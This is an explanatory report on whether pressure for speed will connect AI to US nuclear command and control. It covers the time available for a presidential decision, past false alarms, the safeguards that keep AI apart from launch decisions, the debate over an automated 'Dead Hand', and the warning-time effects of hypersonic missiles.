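# Will the Pressure for Speed Connect AI to Nuclear and Conventional Military Command?

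## Nuclear and conventional command, and what keeps AI apart from them

Military command is the work of finding out what an enemy is doing, deciding how to respond and getting forces to carry out the decision. Nuclear command, control and communications, which the Pentagon calls NC3, is the people, procedures, sensors and links that leaders use to learn of an attack, decide, and order or withhold nuclear use. Conventional command is the same work for all other forces, from finding and choosing targets to ordering strikes and checking the results. Computers have helped with both since the 1950s. In the past decade armed forces have also begun to adopt software that learns from examples, and lately the language models behind chatbots, mostly for conventional work. Analysts disagree about whether such software will spread to nuclear command, and about whether pressure to act quickly would be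 the cause.

### Two forecasts

The argument that pressure for speed will connect AI to nuclear command starts with conventional war. The Department of the Air Force's AI strategy (2026) describes threats "too fast, too numerous, and too complex for human operators to manage alone." If that is right, commanders will hand more of the work to machines, and those who refuse will lose. Nuclear command would then be hard to keep separate, because a fast conventional war can threaten a country's leaders and nuclear forces before anyone has used a nuclear weapon. The Nation's *Alexa, Send Nukes* predicts that the "firebreak" between the two kinds of war will shrink as battle speeds up, until nobody can stop automation from spreading across it. This could happen without any government choosing it. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are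 Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams describes people who still make the decisions but have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up.

The best evidence of intent for this forecast comes from American policy. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, a January memo issued under the Pentagon's new secondary name, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

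The memo went to every combatant command, including US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates the nuclear forces. The memo's public text neither mentions nuclear weapons nor exempts them. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of NC3 modernization, reports that classified Pentagon directives and instructions govern the certification of nuclear command equipment. Because these are not statutes, the board's authority could on paper extend to them, although nothing in the memo suggests that Hegseth had them in mind.

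The opposite forecast rests on the differences between nuclear and conventional command. A state with a secure second strike, which usually means missile submarines that would survive any attack, can retaliate hours or days later. It gains very little by saving a minute, and a mistaken launch could destroy it. Leaders also dislike giving up personal control of large decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect most leaders to refuse automated launch for such reasons. They also cite the dangers of hacking and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that some of the risks are inherent in software that learns from data. If so, better engineering will not remove them all, and cautious institutions will have a lasting reason to refuse automation.

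There is also some evidence that the pressure for speed has not spilled over much into nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They wrote this after the United States had used AI to support intelligence and planning for operations in Iran, and a war is when one would expect such a spillover. However, they mention work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, and a spillover could easily take years.

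Part of the disagreement is about whether speed helps. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer sooner, giving the president more time to confer with more people. Williams fears that AI will leave less time to decide. Both could be right about different programs. Software that confirms a launch a minute earlier gives the president another minute to deliberate, but proposing a counterstrike while the warning is still coming in encourages everyone to skip deliberation.

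Analysts also disagree about the role of rivalry. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a state is most likely to feel forced to automate if it fears a stronger enemy will kill its leaders, fears losing a conventional war too quickly to respond, or is already losing and turns to nuclear threats. They think the pressure falls mainly on weak, frightened states, and that more survivable second-strike forces relieve much of it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre allowed that competition might push militaries to hand control to machines. But he disputes the phrase "arms race", since AI takes only about 1% of the US defence budget, and prefers "adoption competition".

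The forecasts also differ over whether institutions can resist the pressure for speed, which is the hardest part for outsiders to judge. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, that as far as he could tell the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how AI should enter NC3. Congress has at least included a policy statement in the defence law for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes.

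### The five functions of nuclear command

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, divides NC3 into five functions. They are easiest to understand by imagining a missile attack on the United States.

Detection, warning and attack characterization means noticing a launch and working out what it is. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Dual phenomenology requires two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles to agree before officers treat an attack as confirmed.

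Adaptive nuclear planning supplies the possible responses. STRATCOM keeps a library of prepared strike plans, and its planners can also tailor options as a crisis unfolds.

Presidential decision-making conferencing is a series of secure calls. Officials first assess the sensor data in an early conference. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and STRATCOM. Under launch on warning, which means firing in response to sensor reports before any warhead has landed, all of this has to happen while the missile is in flight.

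To order a nuclear strike, the president picks an option and proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater to reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and no one can complete the steps alone.

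Managing and directing nuclear forces goes on every day, whether or not there is an attack. It covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the crews and weapons.

The Pentagon's handbook words the list differently. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) gives the handbook's version as situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Situation monitoring covers much more than detecting missiles, including assessments by field commanders, classified intelligence and open sources on any event of interest. An analyst who uses a chatbot to summarize foreign news about a rival's submarines is therefore arguably working inside NC3 under the handbook's list, but not under the Posture Review's.

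Nuclear command must meet two demands. Positive control is the assurance that weapons will fire when properly ordered, and negative control is the assurance that they will never fire otherwise. Officers call the pair "always/never". The two conflict, because an extra lock makes an accident less likely but slows a legitimate order, and a shortcut around the lock does the reverse. In the United States, an order is proper only if it comes from the president, and the others on the call advise. A program could therefore affect a launch without authority over any weapon, by shaping what the president believes during the few minutes of the decision.

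### How conventional command differs

Conventional command has no such single point. Commanders at many levels give orders, and in a busy campaign they do so all day. A military can recover from most mistakes. It can follow a missed strike with another, and a staff can drop a bad plan the next morning. Deaths from a mistaken strike cannot be undone, but the campaign goes on and the staff can learn from the error.

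Hegseth's memo depends on this. He wants units to put AI tools in operators' hands, collect feedback within days and treat failure as something that "accelerates learning". One of his projects, Agent Network, is to build AI agents for tasks from battle management and decision support to "kill chain execution", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The Air Force calls AI the engine of CJADC2, the Pentagon's effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all services and allies.

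Learning from failure requires many trials and errors that do little harm, and nuclear command allows neither. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that no model or simulation captures the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. A tool's success in conventional operations is therefore rather weak evidence of how it would perform in a nuclear crisis.

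### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" from sensing to action. If a missile is approaching an air-defence battery with a human in the loop, the battery fires only when a crew member presses the button. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless someone stops it. With the human out of the loop, it fires by itself and nobody can intervene.

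The labels show where a human last acts, but not how much that person knows. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, is an example. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it watched for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer on duty. A human was still in the loop, but the system determined which one, and that officer would have known little beyond what it reported.

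### Old automation and new

The United States began work on SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, in the early 1950s as a defence against Soviet bombers. Its large computers, linked in one of the first computer networks, processed radar data, tracked aircraft and helped guide interceptors toward them. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, completed in 1961, automatically filtered cluttered radar returns to find possible missiles. From 1970, Defense Support Program satellites distinguished the heat of rocket plumes from the background.

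Automation of this kind follows rules that people wrote, such as reporting a launch when a signal has certain properties. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can test the program case by case and trace a wrong answer to its source. Even so, in 1979 a training tape at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, produced a false warning of a Soviet strike, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another. Both raised the alert level of nuclear forces, but investigators could identify what had failed in each case. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile warning still depends on rule-based software and that human operators validate what it finds.

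In machine learning, by contrast, engineers give a program many examples, and it adjusts its internal settings until its answers fit them. Deep learning does this with many layers of computation, and it is very good at jobs for which nobody can write the rules, such as recognizing a vehicle in a blurry photograph. But there is no written rule to inspect, and the program may behave oddly on inputs unlike its examples. Nobody has examples of a large nuclear attack to train on. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still sees room for newer AI in processing, verifying and presenting warning information.

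Large language models are deep-learning systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions or draft documents on almost any subject. In September 2025 Shanahan, a lieutenant general, thought them too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. They have become much more capable since, which weakens his complaint about brittleness more than the one about opacity. His other worry has held up better. An analyst may use a language model for some unrelated purpose, the result may pass into a broader assessment, and that assessment may end up in nuclear planning with no record of where the wording came from.

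### Four kinds of separation

Separation here means whatever keeps AI from issuing or shaping an order. It comes in four kinds, which work quite differently.

Isolated hardware is the simplest barrier to AI. Many components of nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) use analog technology, which the Pentagon is only now replacing with digital equipment. A device that cannot run modern software or receive data from it keeps AI out even if no rule forbids it.

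One way to limit AI's role in military command is to allow it only to advise. NORAD's Pathfinder, for example, combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. This helps operators assess threats faster, but they still make the assessments themselves, and Pathfinder does not issue orders.

Organizational rules keep tasks separate. During the Cold War, the United States made NORAD responsible for detecting and judging an attack and Strategic Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor, responsible for carrying out a response. This separation made an automatic or accidental launch less likely.

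Permissive action links are electronic locks that prevent crews from arming most US nuclear weapons without the right code. Hays notes that their designers meant them to slow the process and leave room for human oversight, and that AI tuned for speed may conflict with that purpose.

Any one of these safeguards can weaken while the others hold. New digital equipment can end a warning radar's isolation without changing the locks on the warheads. Pathfinder can remain officially advisory while tired operators stop questioning the picture it gives them. The damage would be harder to see if the rule requiring two kinds of sensor to agree stayed in force but the same learning program came to filter the data from both. Agreement between the satellite and the radar would then be weaker evidence, because one flaw in the program could distort the data from both.

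Whether AI is connected to nuclear command has no single answer, and writers who seem to contradict one another are often answering different questions. In September 2025 Mishra and Reiner described automation and AI as part of nuclear operations for decades, but they were counting rule-based software. That same month Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, while calling its indirect arrival in neighbouring systems "all but certain". Williams wrote a year later that AI was already beginning to enter the nuclear enterprise, and her examples included intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. All three can be right, so an answerable question has to name the function, the kind of software and the barrier. One such question is whether a learning program filters the satellite data behind an attack warning, and whether a radar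 that the program does not touch must still confirm the warning.

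## How many minutes a nuclear decision has

A president who waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning uses up minutes that may be scarce. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher who co-founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, estimates that a missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from the other side of the world and about 15 from a submarine stationed close in. Blair thought the whole launch process was dangerously fast. His opponents dispute the danger and the remedy, but not the flight times.

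### From the first satellite report to the last possible order

Satellites give the first warning, after comparing the heat of a rocket motor with that of missiles they have detected before. Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the 1980 false alarms for the Senate, explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that officers do not trust satellites alone because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give similar infrared signals. A satellite that ignored every doubtful signal might miss a real launch.

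Dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must agree, deals with this problem. Radar tracks a solid object, so whatever triggers a false alarm on the satellite is unlikely to trigger one on the radar. But radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, the early northern radars gave about 15 minutes of warning. By then a missile from a Russian silo would be halfway to its target.

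Officers start work before radar detects anything. Blair says warning crews have three minutes from the first reports to judge whether North America is under attack. If the threat looks real, secure calls go to increasingly senior people and then to the president. STRATCOM's commander then explains the options, in as little as 30 seconds, and the president may have six minutes or less to decide.

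Carrying out the order takes several minutes more. The Pentagon needs a few seconds to check the president's code and a couple of minutes to write and send the message. Minuteman crews need a little over a minute for their checklist, and Blair puts the time from the president's order to the launch of as many as 400 missiles at under five minutes. The missiles must also get clear of the area before the warheads arrive. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive (2019) published, allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude.

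These figures give a rough time budget for a Russian attack on American silos, assuming one minute for the first satellite report and two minutes to bring the president into the call and brief him.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Could software shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rockets | By seconds |
| 1–4 | Warning crews judge whether the reports show an attack | Yes |
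| 4–15 | Officers confer while they wait for radar | The conferring, but not the wait |
| 15–17 | The president joins the call and hears the options | In part |
| 17–23 | The president deliberates and chooses | No |
| 23–25 | The Pentagon checks the code and sends the order | By a minute or so |
| 25–28 | Crews complete their checklists and fire | Hardly |
| 28–30 | The American missiles climb clear | No |
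| 30 | Russian warheads arrive | No |

The president gets six minutes in this budget, and other estimates differ mainly in what they count. The Congressional Research Service (2024) allows less than 10 minutes for the president to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* leaves "at best 2-3 minutes" after subtracting the time for assessment and launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's figure of up to 28 minutes covers everything except launching the missiles. Even six minutes may be an overestimate. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes only the president and STRATCOM's commander were on the line.

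Software would save the president less time than the table might suggest. Crews assess the satellite data during the wait for radar, so finishing in one minute instead of three gives the president no extra time if his part still starts at minute 15. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) concluded that even perfect detection would provide "only additional seconds or minutes" in a large attack.

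The largest block of time in the budget is the eleven minutes before radar confirmation. Officers could bring the president in at minute 4, on satellite evidence alone, and let him consult while the radars search. That would give him up to 19 minutes to think before the deadline, but it would also mean waking presidents for events that turn out to be harmless. Officers could instead ask for a decision sooner by accepting a program's high-confidence assessment in place of radar confirmation. That would also count as faster warning, but it would remove the check that dual phenomenology exists to provide and give the president no extra time to think.

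A missile launched from a submarine leaves much less time. If it flies for 15 minutes and the American silo missiles need seven minutes to get away, the president must decide within eight minutes of its launch. The first report and assessment take four of those minutes, which leaves four for radar confirmation, the call, the briefing and the choice. A faster assessment would matter here. A missile launched from even closer may leave no time at all. Coastal radars of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive. Hypersonic glide vehicles could also shorten the warning.

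Submarine missiles threaten command posts as well as silos. Hart and Goldwater warned that these missiles could destroy a large part of the ground sensors and command posts, so the United States might have full use of its warning system only briefly. A president could therefore feel hurried by a threat to Washington even if most of the silos were safe for another 15 minutes.

### Why silo missiles set the deadline

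The deadline at minute 23 applies only if the president wants to fire the silo missiles before they are hit, which is called launch on warning. Launch under attack, as Hays uses the term, means waiting to launch until the first warheads have exploded. Riding out an attack means waiting until it is over, then deciding how to respond with whatever has survived.

Writers do not agree on what the middle term, "launch under attack", means. Lewis uses it for firing while the enemy missiles are still in the air, which is the same as launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues avoided both terms and wrote "employ before destruction", which makes the reason for the hurry clear. The United States does not announce which course it would take. Hays thinks its plans contain elements of all three and that the ambiguity is deliberate.

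Silo missiles create the time pressure because they cannot move. Chambers and colleagues compare them with submarines, which are very hard to find on patrol and can take evasive action if threatened, and with bombers, which are vulnerable at known bases but can fly elsewhere with enough warning. A silo missile can escape an attack only by being launched, and the command system gives the president the option to launch it promptly.

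A secure second strike makes losing the silos less serious, and Blair says that submarines at sea could wait months for an order. Chambers and colleagues add that a strike on a few silos would create little pressure, because hundreds of land-based missiles would remain. The pressure would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. On this reasoning, the 30-minute limit applies to the silo missiles, and the ability to retaliate lasts much longer.

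Blair concluded that the United States should scrap its silo missiles and give up launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option. A Russian planner who knows that the silos may be empty when his warheads arrive cannot be confident of disarming the United States, and they think this helps deter an attack. They also argue that the silos give an attacker hundreds of targets to hit, spread over several thousand square miles, and that without them there would be far fewer. This is a serious argument for having silo missiles but a weaker one for hurrying the president, since the attacker's doubt depends on what the United States might do and does not require a president who is ready to do it.

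Chambers and colleagues also disagree with Blair about current practice. They say several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said officers never accepted riding out an attack "at the operational level" and built procedures that pushed the president toward early launch. Both accounts could be accurate, because the president can have a written policy of taking his time while everyone around him learns from exercises to expect an immediate order.

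A secure second strike does not remove all of the pressure to decide quickly. Submarines cannot retaliate if no valid order can reach them, and a president who expects to die or lose his communications may want to act first. Blair agrees with Chambers and colleagues on this point, and both want command links that would survive an attack. Better links would probably give a president more time to deliberate than faster warning software would, because they would remove a reason to decide before the warheads land.

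Chambers and colleagues think a president would most probably consider using nuclear weapons after an enemy had used one in a regional war. That decision would have no 30-minute deadline. The pressure would come from the enemy's possible next strike, a worsening battle and nervous allies, and it would build over hours or days. Leaders would mostly need to know what the enemy intended and what the first explosion had done, and the sensors built to time an incoming missile provide little of that information.

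### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

According to the National Security Archive, the false warning of 9 November 1979 occurred when software that simulated an attack, for testing NORAD's computers, somehow reached the live warning display. The commander of NORAD later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The Archive found that the familiar explanation, that someone at NORAD loaded a training tape by mistake, simplifies what happened.

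In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter the timing of the alarm. Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites detected no launches. The officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes. By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

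The separate paths from the sensors to the command posts made this possible. If officers had seen only NORAD's processed picture, they would have had nothing to compare it with. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* argues that the more important strategic role of warning satellites has been to reassure leaders that no attack is under way. In 1979 that reassurance took up to six minutes, which is as long as Blair estimates the president would have to decide.

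Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, gives a more frightening version in his memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes. In his account, Brzezinski hears by telephone at three in the morning that some 250 missiles are coming, then that there are 2,200. He is a minute from calling Carter when he learns that the other sensors show nothing. Brzezinski told Blair a similar story in 2009, but Blair links it to a defective computer chip, the cause of the 1980 alarms, so the details are uncertain. Brown's memo, written within weeks, is better evidence of how long the check took.

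The alarms of June 1980 came from a much smaller fault. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos. On 3 June the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more. Hart and Goldwater report that Strategic Air Command's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and that bomber crews nevertheless started their engines.

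All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Their sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the data showed different attacks at different posts. But the episode lasted about half an hour, partly because NORAD could not see what its own machine was sending. Finding the cause took longer, and NORAD ran the system in the same configuration until the error came back on 6 June and the bomber crews started their engines again.

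Hart and Goldwater report that 147 possible threats to North America reached the first level of conference in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Four went on to the second level, two of them because of computer faults, and none reached the president. Chambers and colleagues rely on this kind of record when they call a mistaken American launch extremely unlikely, adding that officers also weigh the international situation when they judge a warning. That should make a false alarm easy to dismiss in peacetime, but it could make one more believable in a crisis. The National Security Archive cites the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with high tension or Soviet missile tests.

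On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites falsely reported five American missiles, probably because of the angle at which sunlight was reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He had to rely on the satellites alone because Soviet radars could not yet have detected missiles coming over the horizon. The radars detected nothing in the minutes that followed. Faster processing of the satellite data would have delivered the false report sooner without correcting it.

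### What happens to a saved minute

Some hope that faster processing will leave leaders more time to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reported. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect software that combines data from many sensors to reduce false positives and confirm threats sooner. Agahi adds that a program could monitor the sensors for signs of malfunction. None of these forecasts includes a measurement of how many minutes a president would gain.

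The response to the June 1980 alarms offers some support for this. Within months, NORAD added programs that checked each outgoing message against the original data, along with a screen showing what the other posts were receiving. Strategic Air Command also changed its rule for the duty officer, who had been under instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first. Better computing came with a slower reaction because Strategic Air Command had decided to require the comparison.

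The pessimistic view is that commanders will use up any saved time by speeding up the procedure. The best evidence is the addition of satellites to the warning system, which raised the warning of a land-based attack from about 15 minutes to between 25 and 30, according to the National Security Archive. In principle the president could have used the extra time to deliberate, but in the Carter and Reagan years planners wrote launch on warning and launch under attack into the war plans. According to the archive's summary of his work, Blair thought this weakened earlier safeguards, such as the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

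The military wanted the option to fire on warning before it had the satellites that made it more practical. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, also among the National Security Archive's documents, already suggested that a "fire on warning doctrine" was the best answer to Soviet submarine missiles.

Estimates of the president's time have also barely grown. By Gates's account, Brzezinski put it at three to seven minutes in 1979, and Blair put it at six or less in 2018. These are rough figures from people with different purposes, and missile flight times limit how long a president could have. Still, nothing in them suggests that four decades of faster computers had given presidents longer to deliberate.

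Blair writes that STRATCOM now tries to get a head start by activating the procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack, sometimes before a missile has left the ground. This gives the president more time to decide, but with less certainty about the threat. He writes that even the closest calls of the Cold War did not reach the president, whereas presidents heard of ambiguous threats several times in the decade before 2018. The growing number of missile tests in Asia also contributed to this change. Blair says that exercises still pressed the president for a quick answer after President Obama had ordered the Pentagon to find ways to increase decision time. Much of his account rests on sources he does not name.

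Chambers and colleagues saw some improvement in the same period. Conference scripts had become more conversational, and training no longer focused so heavily on a massive attack. They wanted the president's advisers to rehearse as well, since an adviser who is learning the procedure during a crisis loses time that better sensors can't make up. Because extra warning time helps so little in a large attack, they suggested that the United States could prioritize reducing false alarms and keep several independent sources of warning even as the technology improves.

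## Hypersonic missiles and warning time

Officers can check a satellite report against radar because a ballistic missile climbs high enough for a distant radar to detect it. A hypersonic glide vehicle stays much lower for most of its flight. After a rocket carries it up and releases it, it glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Russia has begun to field one, Avangard, and China and the United States have their own programs. Some American strategists think these weapons will leave a president so little time that only a machine could respond before the warheads landed.

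### A proposal to automate the response

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made this case in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. In the 1950s, they wrote, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut the warning time to half an hour or less, and they argued that Russia's newest weapons would cut it again. These included cruise missiles that are hard to detect, Avangard, and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. For hypersonic cruise missiles, which run an engine all the way to the target, they quoted a RAND engineer who thought there might be six minutes between launch and impact. They feared that an attacker would use such weapons to destroy command posts and communications before the president could give any orders.

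Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies before turning to automation. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack and then respond, for instance by moving its land-based missiles onto roads and railways. It could strike first if intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could station nuclear missiles near Russia and China, so that their leaders faced the same short warning and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in all three. Absorbing an attack means accepting many American deaths, they called pre-emption "antithetical to American values", and negotiation fails if one nuclear power refuses to take part.

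Under Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option, the president would decide ahead of time how to respond to each kind of attack. A program would then detect an attack, work out which approved response applied and order the launch. They pointed out that this went further than Russia's Perimeter, since the program would assess the attack and choose the response itself.

*Strangelove redux* (Field 2019), a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summed up the idea as giving AI "control over the launch button". That describes the system fairly, but its proposers were less sure of it than their title suggests. They wrote that the United States "may need" it, and they admitted that AI fails often. They noted that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nuclear war allows no such practice. They thought AI was better suited to helping people detect an attack and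 match it to a plan, which would ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree". They mainly wanted planners to stop ignoring the problem, whichever remedy they chose.

Most of the time Lowther and McGiffin's system would save comes from having the president decide before an attack. The program itself would judge whether an attack was real and what kind it was. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, warning systems falsely reported attacks, and the officers on duty recognized the errors. Automation also would not by itself avoid the loss of life that Lowther and McGiffin cite as a reason not to absorb an attack. A retaliatory launch does not stop warheads already in flight, so it saves American lives only if the threat of it deters the attack.

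### Ballistic, glide and fractional-orbit paths

A ballistic missile's rocket burns for a few minutes, and then the warhead coasts to its target under gravity. On the most efficient path it climbs more than 1,000 km. On a depressed trajectory the rocket turns toward the target early, and the warhead flies lower and arrives sooner. Either way, once the rocket has burned out, officers can calculate where the warhead will land.

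A glider launches on the same kind of rocket. It coasts briefly above the atmosphere, dives back in, pulls up and glides for thousands of kilometres. It can turn left or right as it glides, and then it dives onto the target.

A fractional-orbit weapon enters a low orbit and brakes before completing a circuit, which lets an attacker choose the direction of approach. China tested a glider on such a path in 2021. The large American warning radars mostly face north, toward the shortest routes from Russia and China, or out over the two oceans, so a weapon arriving from the south would avoid many of them. Beijing is about 10,400 km from Omaha over the north but about 29,600 km by the southern route, which takes over an hour at orbital speed. Satellites would detect the rocket early, but it would look much like an ordinary satellite launch. The warning could be twice as long as for a normal missile,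 but it would be useless until someone worked out what the rocket was carrying.

### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low objects. Picture a line that leaves the radar, just grazes the ground and continues until it meets the missile. Together with the lines from the radar and the missile to the Earth's centre, it makes a right-angled triangle. The angle at the centre has the cosine R/(R+h), where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and h is the missile's height. Multiplying that angle, in radians, by R gives s, the distance over the ground at which the missile first appears:

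s = R·arccos(R/(R+h))

For a glider at an altitude of 40 km, the distance is about 710 km, which it would cover in two minutes at 6 km/s. Faster gliders fly higher, because only a fast one can stay up in very thin air. The table uses two of the matching pairs of speed and altitude that Tracy and Wright (2021) calculated in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*.

| Object | Height | Speed | Distance at which it appears | Time to reach the radar |
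|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glider, simple example | 40 km | 6 km/s | 710 km | 2 minutes |
| Glider early in its glide | 50 km | 6 km/s | 800 km | Just over 2 minutes |
| Glider that has slowed down | 37 km | 3.5 km/s | 685 km | Just over 3 minutes |
| Ballistic warhead near the top of its arc | 1,200 km | 6 km/s | 3,600 km | 10 minutes |

The distance for the ballistic warhead is a maximum, but the time is probably an underestimate, because a warhead covers ground more slowly at the top of its arc. The northern radars are also closer to Russia than the targets are, which adds warning time.

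Losing seven or eight minutes of warning matters because it could prevent radar from confirming a satellite report before the president's deadline for launching the silo missiles. Radar normally does so about eight minutes before that deadline. A radar near the silos would detect gliders only two or three minutes before they landed, after the deadline had passed. A radar farther north could help only if a glider passed within about 800 km of it, and a glider can steer around it. The president would have to launch on satellite evidence alone or wait for the warheads to land. This loss of confirmation is a better reason for concern than the weapons' speed, but it does not favour an automated launch, because the program would have the same unconfirmed satellite data as the president.

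### Speed and visibility

Tracy and Wright tested the claim about speed by modelling the HTV-2, an experimental American glider. They compared its delivery times with those of a ballistic warhead of equal weight launched on the same rocket, at ranges from about 6,000 to 8,500 km. The warhead on a depressed trajectory arrived first, and its lead grew with distance. The glider had only a modest lead over a warhead on the ordinary high arc. Drag slows the glider so much that one starting at 6 km/s loses half its speed over 6,000 km.

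In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to Lowther and McGiffin, O'Brien (2019) wrote that gliders are slower than traditional long-range missiles and therefore give leaders more warning. Tracy and Wright's figures support this only in comparison with a missile on a depressed trajectory, so O'Brien overstated the point. But the figures do not show that gliders greatly shorten intercontinental flight times either.

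Gliders are also easier to detect from space than from the ground. Their rockets produce the same bright plume as any long-range missile, and an attack on hundreds of silos would need many rockets, so warning crews would learn of a large attack as early as they would with ballistic missiles. Friction with the air then heats a glider to well over 1,000 °C at the start of its glide, whereas a ballistic warhead coasting through space is usually below room temperature. Tracy and Wright estimated that the older Defense Support Program satellites could detect a glider starting at 6 km/s for its first 19 minutes of gliding, in which it would cover about three quarters of its maximum range. The newer SBIRS satellites should be able to follow it for almost the whole glide. Once it became too dim for them, it could travel only about 400 km farther and 200 km to either side.

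There are two reasons to treat these results with caution. First, HTV-2 last flew in 2011, and Breaking Defense (2021) asked whether it was a good model for newer weapons, noting that Tracy and Wright had acknowledged that better designs would significantly change the calculations. Second, a glider can be bright enough to detect but still difficult to track. Tracy and Wright calculated how much infrared light a glider gives off and compared it with estimates of what the sensors can pick up, but reliable tracking also requires software that separates a fast, turning object from the background. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) that existing satellites do not easily detect, identify or track hypersonic weapons.

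### How much of the problem is new

Since the 1960s, submarines close to the American coast have been able to cut warning time to as little as Lowther and McGiffin feared. The hypersonic cruise missile would arrive in six minutes mostly because it would be launched nearby. At five times the speed of sound, about 1.5 km/s at its cruising altitude, it would cover roughly 540 km in that time. An ordinary ballistic missile fired from the same place would take about as long.

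Unlike gliders, cruise missiles might be missed by both satellites and radars, because they have small launch plumes, fly low and can take roundabout routes. O'Brien accepted that submarines could fire them at Washington from off the coast, but he argued that this threat had existed for decades and was hard to describe as larger than in the Cold War, when dozens of Soviet submarines might have carried such missiles. Even if the threat is larger now, software could not respond to an undetected attack until after the first explosions, and by then a force that can survive an attack has time to wait for a human order.

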